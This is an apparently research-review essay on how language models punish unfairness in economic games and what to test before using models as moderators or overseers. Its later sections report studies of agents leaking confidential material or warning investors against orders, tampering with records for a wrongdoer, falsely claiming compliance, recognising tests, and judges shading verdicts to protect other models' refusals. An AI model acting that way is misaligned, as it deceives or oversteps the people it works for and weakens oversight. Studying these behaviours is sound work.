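The base model predicted people better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 comparisons. Telling the models to act fairly, selfishly or emotionally changed this little. In one-shot games, however, the post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models, and they also predicted better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards how people are supposed to behave, and away from the retaliation and give-and-take that develop as a game goes on.

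This is only indirect evidence about punishment, because predicting a player's choice is different from making one. GPT-5.4, for example, could describe how people play but didn't play that way itself. A correlation also can't show whether a model punishes less or more than people do. If a model raised its predicted chance of rejection by 20 percentage points for every offer, its correlation with human choices would stay the same. Most of the punishment games are also one-shot or pair the model with new players each round, which is closer to the setting where post-training helped.

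A much larger dataset gives the same general result. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on records of experiments with 208,021 people. The base version predicted people's responses better than the post-trained version in almost every comparison. The post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often, so their greater certainty doesn't fully explain the difference.

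The average effects were small: 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. But the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people. Alibaba's post-training therefore seems to have moved its models further from human behaviour over time. That is consistent with Qwen3's extreme punishment rates, although the measure covers many kinds of experiment and doesn't show whether post-training made models punish more or less.

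Post-training could make models punish too readily if the developer rewards answers that object to injustice, or too little if it rewards patience or reasoning that maximizes the model's own points. Because post-training could account for either result, it is a weak explanation unless we know what each developer rewarded.

There is also evidence that some social behaviour comes from earlier training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examines how Llama-3-8B chooses between cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers treated each layer's output as if it were the final one to see which choice the model favoured at that point.

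In the post-trained version, the probability of cooperating rose to 95% in the late layers and then fell to 39% in the final one. In the base version, it rose to about 99% and stayed high. So the model tended to cooperate before post-training, and post-training weakened that tendency. This contradicts the common assumption that models cooperate because developers trained them to be nice.

The finding comes from one small model, and the base version played no games in this test, so its internal lean may not match its behaviour. In the same paper, Llama-3-70B ended with an 82% lean towards cooperation on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it defected almost every time when it played with such prompts. The test also involved cooperation, not punishment.

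Even if the finding holds for punishment, post-training could still cause differences between developers' models. The base models could start with similar tendencies that post-training then weakens or strengthens by different amounts. But the finding does mean that researchers can't assume a tendency came from post-training just because they found it in an assistant.

### Recognizing the experiment

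Economists have written about the ultimatum game for more than forty years, so training data probably contains many descriptions of it. A model might recognize the game and reproduce an answer from that data without evaluating the offer.

A model that reproduces what it has learned from the literature could punish more or less than people do, depending on which part it draws on. Accounts of experiments describe people rejecting unfair offers and paying to punish selfish players, and a model that treated this as the expected answer could punish more than people do. In textbook theory, the responder accepts any positive amount, which is almost exactly what GPT-5 mini did.

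The best evidence that recognizing the game matters again comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Llama-3-8B cooperated 2% of the time when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos presented the game by name, and 51% of the time when they described the same payoffs as a neutral task without the name. The 51% rate varied greatly between runs.

Three larger models, Llama-3-70B and two from the Qwen2.5 family, cooperated every time when the game had its usual name. Without the name, they still cooperated almost every time as long as the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. On six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, average cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%. These models seem to have responded more to the word "Cooperate" than to the payoffs.

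Other models cooperate even without the word. When Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 71.5% of the time across ten games. The model might have recognized some of the games from their payoffs, since his standard prisoner's dilemma used the same familiar numbers as the named version.

Recall is a weaker explanation for the differences between developers. The classic experiments are easy to find, so all five developers' models have probably learned about them. Recall could explain why Qwen3-235B-Instruct punished six times as often as Gemini 3 Pro only if the two models recalled different lessons or relied on recall to different degrees. A model applying the classic lesson that people punish unfair dividers might punish too much in Lei and colleagues' onlooker game, because the splits in that game were much milder than the classic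 ones.

### The same prompt, different responses

All ten models in the FairMindSim study received the same instructions, so the prompt can explain their differences only if they responded to it differently. They may have, since the emotion questions in Liu and colleagues' onlooker game raised punishment much more in R1 and V3 than in people.

Lei and colleagues also asked for emotion ratings. If these questions had the same effects in their game, removing them would cut the share of unequal splits that V3 punishes from about 86% to 38% or less. The share that people punish would fall from about 42% to 27%, so most of the gap between V3 and people would disappear. R1 would still punish up to 80% of unequal splits. This calculation is rough, and there is no equivalent figure for the Qwen models, but it suggests that part of the gap between developers could come from asking for emotion ratings.

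The persona in the prompt may also explain some of the differences. FairMindSim told models to be conscientious and prosocial, and a model that followed this instruction more literally might punish more. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 both punished more often in Li and Shirado's onlooker game, which had no persona. The two games differ in too many ways to isolate the persona's effect, but models can punish heavily without a prosocial persona.

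A detailed persona also doesn't make a model a good stand-in for a particular person. Binz and colleagues gave models details such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers. This changed how well the models predicted that participant's choices by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. A model playing 1,017 personas may therefore still differ from the 1,017 people those personas describe.

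Small changes in wording can also alter moral choices. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In the group games, the name of the sanction changed how much small Qwen models contributed. If models from different developers react differently to such details, a ranking based on one prompt may change when the prompt is reworded.

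Playing for imaginary money should make punishment more common, because the model loses nothing by giving it up. This might partly explain why some models punish so often, but Gemini 3 Pro also played for imaginary money, and its choices mostly matched those of a player who wanted to keep points. The lack of real money could explain a difference between developers only if some models treat points as valuable and others don't.

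### How to separate the explanations

These explanations predict different results if researchers change one feature of the onlooker game at a time. The table lists each feature and the result that would support the corresponding explanation.

| Explanation | Direction it predicts | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for inaction | Under-punishment | Models punish much more when the penalty happens unless they cancel it |
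| Post-training | Either, depending on what the developer rewarded | Base models from different developers punish at similar rates, but their post-trained versions don't |
| Recall | Over-punishment from accounts of experiments, under-punishment from textbook theory | Punishment rates change when the same payoffs appear in an unfamiliar task |
| Prompt | Mostly over-punishment, from moral language, emotion questions and imaginary money | Punishment rates become more similar across developers with neutral wording |

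A test for bias toward inaction must change the default without changing the payoffs. Suppose the divider keeps 18 points, and the onlooker can give up 6 of their own 10 points to take all of the divider's away. In the usual version, an onlooker who does nothing keeps 10 points and the divider keeps 18. In the reversed version, the penalty applies by default, so an onlooker who does nothing ends up with 4 points and the divider with none, while cancelling the penalty restores both amounts. A model whose choices depended only on the outcome would punish equally often in both versions, whereas one biased toward inaction would punish more often in the reversed version.

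If changing the prompt moved every model's punishment rate by a similar amount, the prompt would explain why models differ from people, but not why developers differ from one another. Suppose a neutral prompt cut the average for DeepSeek and Alibaba from 73% to 40% and left the other developers' average at 33%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 7, so the original prompt would account for most of it. If both averages fell by 20 points, the gap would still need another explanation. The experiment would also need a human group that played every variant and several models from each developer, since two Gemini models alone can differ by 36 points.

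Base models often don't follow instructions well enough to play a game in the usual way. Shapira and colleagues' method avoids this problem because researchers could read the probability of "punish" directly, without asking the model to write an answer. Outside researchers can do this with open families such as Qwen, Llama and Olmo, but only the developers have the base versions of the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models.

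## What should be checked before a model enforces rules?

Punishment games provide only part of the information someone needs to choose a model to moderate posts, check a company's compliance, settle disputes or oversee other agents. The games measure how much a player will give up to punish an offence that the experimenter has already pointed out. A model that removes a post gives up nothing, usually follows a written policy, and has to find the violation first.

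Unlike a player in the games, a moderator loses no points by punishing, and this difference matters most for the lenient models. Gemini 3 Pro's choices as an onlooker mostly matched those of a player who wanted to keep points, so its leniency might disappear when it works as a moderator. The heavy punishers' choices depended little on how many points they would lose, so their behaviour should change less. If they still treat small violations almost like large ones, as they did in the games, they could ban people for minor violations.

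### When breaking a rule pays

The games do help show how a low punishment rate can leave unfair dividers better off. Suppose a divider has 30 points and can keep 15, which is fair, or 20, which is not. A punished divider loses everything. If *p* is the chance of punishment, keeping 20 earns 20 × (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 15 whenever *p* is below 25%.

The table applies this to the pooled punishment rates from FairMindSim, Lei and colleagues' onlooker game. The last column shows the share of unfair splits the enforcer would have to notice to make unfairness unprofitable.

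| Enforcer | Average earnings from keeping 20 | Share of unfair splits it must notice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13.0 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | Not enough even at 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.4 | Not enough even at 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 32% |

A selfish divider would therefore cheat under Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and play fair under the other three. Experimenters show players every unfair split, but a real enforcer misses some. If an enforcer punished at the human rate but missed more than about three in ten unfair splits, cheating would become profitable again.

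The pooled rates are only illustrative, because real rates vary with the split and the cost of punishing. If a sixth of the rounds had fair splits that Claude never punished, its rate for unfair splits would be 24%, and keeping 20 points would gain the divider only 0.2 points on average over an even split. Claude's rate for a 20:10 split could easily be above 25% when punishing cost little. Smaller offences are also easier to deter. Keeping 16 points gains only one, so it is no longer worthwhile once the punishment rate passes 6.25%, and even Gemini 3 Pro's pooled rate is higher than that.

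### Punishing the wrong people

The calculation assumes that fair dividers are safe. If the enforcer also punishes fair dividers at a rate *q*, fairness earns only 15 × (1 − *q*), and unfairness stops paying only when

*p* > 25% + 0.75 × *q*.

An enforcer who decides by coin flip has a *p* and a *q* of 50%. Fair dividers earn 7.5 points on average and unfair ones earn 10, so unfair division earns more even though the punishment rate is twice the original threshold. An enforcer who punishes fair and unfair dividers equally often can never make fair division earn more. Wrongful punishment harms innocent people and gives them less reason to behave well, which may be why contributions fell in the small models that punished high contributors in Teo's group games.

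A model can also cause harm by exaggerating how much other people punish. Rai and colleagues point out that when someone asks a model how others will react to their behaviour, it may predict more anger and confrontation than their friends and relatives would show. If many people adjust their behaviour to such predictions, a harmful norm could persist even though most people privately disapprove of it. The researchers suggest that future work should weigh overpredicting punishment differently from failing to predict legitimate enforcement, since the two errors have different social consequences.

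### Agents that find wrongdoing at work

Reporting wrongdoing is a form of norm enforcement, and researchers have tested it in AI agents that use tools such as email and a file system. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model simulates a situation and another acts in it. In one set of tests, an agent doing a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, could find evidence of its employer's wrongdoing deep in the files.

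The agents tried to report the wrongdoing more often when their instructions gave them freedom to act, when the company's leaders were involved and when the conduct was more serious. On a scale from 0 to 1 for attempts to report, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 in the original scenario and GPT-5 about 0.25. GPT-5's score fell below 0.05 when its instructions gave it less freedom. Some agents tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests these agents may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

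*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) measured these false alarms. It gave 12 mostly small models 64 sets of documents that revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine, and 64 similar sets that didn't. The models' task was only to summarize and log the documents, but they could also send emails and export, alter or delete files. On average, the models contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists in 13.0% of runs with wrongdoing and 2.8% of runs without it.

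Harmless documents usually far outnumber incriminating ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many groundless reports. If 50 of a company's 1,000 documents revealed wrongdoing, agents reporting at those average rates would send about 6 or 7 justified reports and 27 groundless ones. Four out of five reports would accuse someone without cause.

The models also differed in how well they distinguished documents showing wrongdoing from harmless ones. Gemma 3 12B contacted outsiders in 43.4% of runs with wrongdoing and, as the paper's overall figures imply, about 9% of harmless runs. For Mistral Small 24B, the rates were 27.5% and about 1%. Qwen Coder 32B barely distinguished between the two, with rates of 7.2% and about 5%. GPT-5 mini contacted anyone, inside or outside the company, in less than 1% of runs, which suits an agent whose only job is to log documents but not one responsible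 for compliance.

Newer models sometimes help the wrongdoer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder closing his company had quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's records at his request. In another, it recognized the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice. In a third, it warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

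In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records every time, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 did so 17 times each, and GPT-5.5 did so 13 times. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and developed this one mainly on two models, so the counts are not a fair ranking.

*I must delete the evidence*, also from 2026, describes a similar test in which most of 16 models helped an employer suppress evidence of a crime. The paper reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI models resisted, possibly because they had trained on similar examples. GPT-5.4's record in the founder scenario suggests that an OpenAI model can still fail a different such test.

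In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, an AI company published a misleading safety result and its leaders told the agent to drop the matter. Agents sent confidential material to outsiders in only 9 of 260 runs. This restraint is partly what developers want. In the rules they had published as of summer 2026, OpenAI told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality on their own initiative, and Anthropic favoured having its models raise concerns or decline to continue. A low reporting rate in these tests therefore doesn't show how a model would behave if its operator had made reporting part of its job.

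Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose a procedure for an agent to report on the organization that makes or runs it. The agent would report first to internal compliance, and could go to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases or if the internal channel failed. The institution would check each claim against the evidence, reveal the reporter's identity only to designated investigators, and guard against false reports. They haven't tested the procedure, but it would give an operator something more definite to test than whether a model "does the right thing".

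### When each agent leaves it to the others

If an organization gives the work to a team of agents, each agent can leave enforcement to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models, comparing single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

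Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a team of one manager and eight coders did, with each coder writing one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in one team task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in another team.

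The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they found it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on safety, but adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes someone else will help. In the recommender task, the three behaviours explained less of the gap, and they consistently explained part of it only with Opus 4.7.

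Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by about 26 points compared with an ordinary team. A document from the manager setting out the safety requirements raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. The lead helped mostly by getting the team to test, find and fix problems, while the document seems to have made each coder more cautious.

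Nobody in these teams broke a rule or faced a penalty, so the study covers noticing a harm and acting on it, not punishment. It also treats the single agent's choice as correct, although a safer program cost more. But the problem it describes would affect any group of models that oversee one another, and the remedy is simple to try. One agent should have explicit responsibility for violations and the authority to act on those outside its own task.

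### Would people accept a model as an enforcer?

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) found little objection to a model that rejects unfair offers. In October 2025, they asked a representative sample of 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible ultimatum offer, from nothing to the whole sum. Some participants judged a person who rejected another person's offer, and others judged a language model that did so on someone's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought others would approve of.

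The researchers expected people to find rejection less appropriate from a model, but the ratings did not differ significantly overall. For offers of up to 30% of the sum, people rated rejection by the model 0.06 to 0.11 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the researchers compared many offers, differences this small could be due to chance. The result doesn't rule out mild disapproval of the model, particularly for the least generous offers.

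In a companion experiment, 1,153 British adults rated most ways of dividing £10 as less appropriate when a model chose them for someone than when a person did. So people may accept a model that enforces fairness but object to one that decides how to share money. Neither experiment involved a moderator or judge who penalizes strangers, and people may also accept a model in a role it performs badly.

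### Checks before and after deployment

Testers should count missed violations and wrongful sanctions separately. The test cases should come from the same kind of material the model will judge, include many harmless examples, and have answers that people decided beforehand. A model that sanctions no one in 100 harmless cases could still have a true wrongful-sanction rate of 3%. On a platform with a million harmless posts a day, that would mean 30,000 wrongful sanctions daily. How many errors of each kind to accept depends on how much harm they do. Missing a threat of violence is worse than missing spam, and wrongly closing someone's account is worse than wrongly hiding one comment.

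Some of the violations should be hard to find. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* made the tool's scenarios more realistic, partly by revealing opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounding them with ordinary material. Some models then missed or ignored those opportunities. The changes also reduced how often models recognized that they were being tested, by a median of 47% among the Claude models. A test with an obvious violation can therefore overstate how much a model will notice, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in actual use.

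Tests should also vary the severity of the offence and the losses that punishment causes. If Liu and colleagues had tested only one level of unfairness, they would have missed how little their models distinguished small offences from large ones. A moderation test could present the same offence at five levels of severity and compare the model's sanctions with those in the policy. Because the model loses nothing by punishing, the test should vary the losses to other people, such as the income a seller loses through a suspension.

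Another useful check is to change the tone of a complaint while keeping the facts the same. In Liu and colleagues' game, emotion ratings had less influence on people's decisions as punishing became more expensive, while their influence on o3-mini's decisions roughly tripled between low and high cost. If an angry complaint leads to a heavier sanction than a calm one about the same act, the model is responding to tone, which the policy probably doesn't mention.

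The same tests should be repeated for each new model version, because punishment rates and cooperation have shifted sharply between versions from the same developer. Honesty about rules also varies between versions. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks whose instructions conflicted with their tests. Among agents that didn't cheat, 54.6% of final reports from versions released before July 2026 mentioned the conflict, compared with 87.2% of those from later versions. An operator's test results for an earlier version would have been out of date within months.

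A model that oversees other agents should examine what they did, because their reports can be false. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents break rules at work, Gemma 4 26B claimed to have complied in 12 of the 20 violations the researchers examined. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made no such false claims, but their samples were only 10 and 5 runs.

Finally, deciding whether a rule was broken should be a separate step from choosing the sanction. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, such as not wanting to help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always "no". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, it answered incorrectly 74.4% of the time. Its error rate fell to 3.3%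 when it was told instead that a "yes" would count against a model. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, between 1% and 14%, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of.

*Context Over Content* (2026) found a more general leniency. When their prompts mentioned consequences, three AI judges sometimes became more lenient, and in those cases they detected about 17% fewer unsafe answers on average. An AI moderator told that its finding will lead to a ban might similarly detect fewer violations.

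An organization can separate the finding from the penalty by asking the model only whether the conduct broke the policy, without mentioning any penalty. A person or a fixed scale can then set the penalty. This also makes mistakes easier to trace, since a wrong finding and an excessive penalty need different corrections.

The first step also needs a precise definition of a violation and a way to pass on doubtful cases. With a stricter definition, Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92.2% of the time despite the stated consequence. Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid answer in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to choose. Even with no stated consequence, Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 27.8% of the time under the original definition, so people would need to keep checking a sample of the model's findings, including cases where it found no violation.
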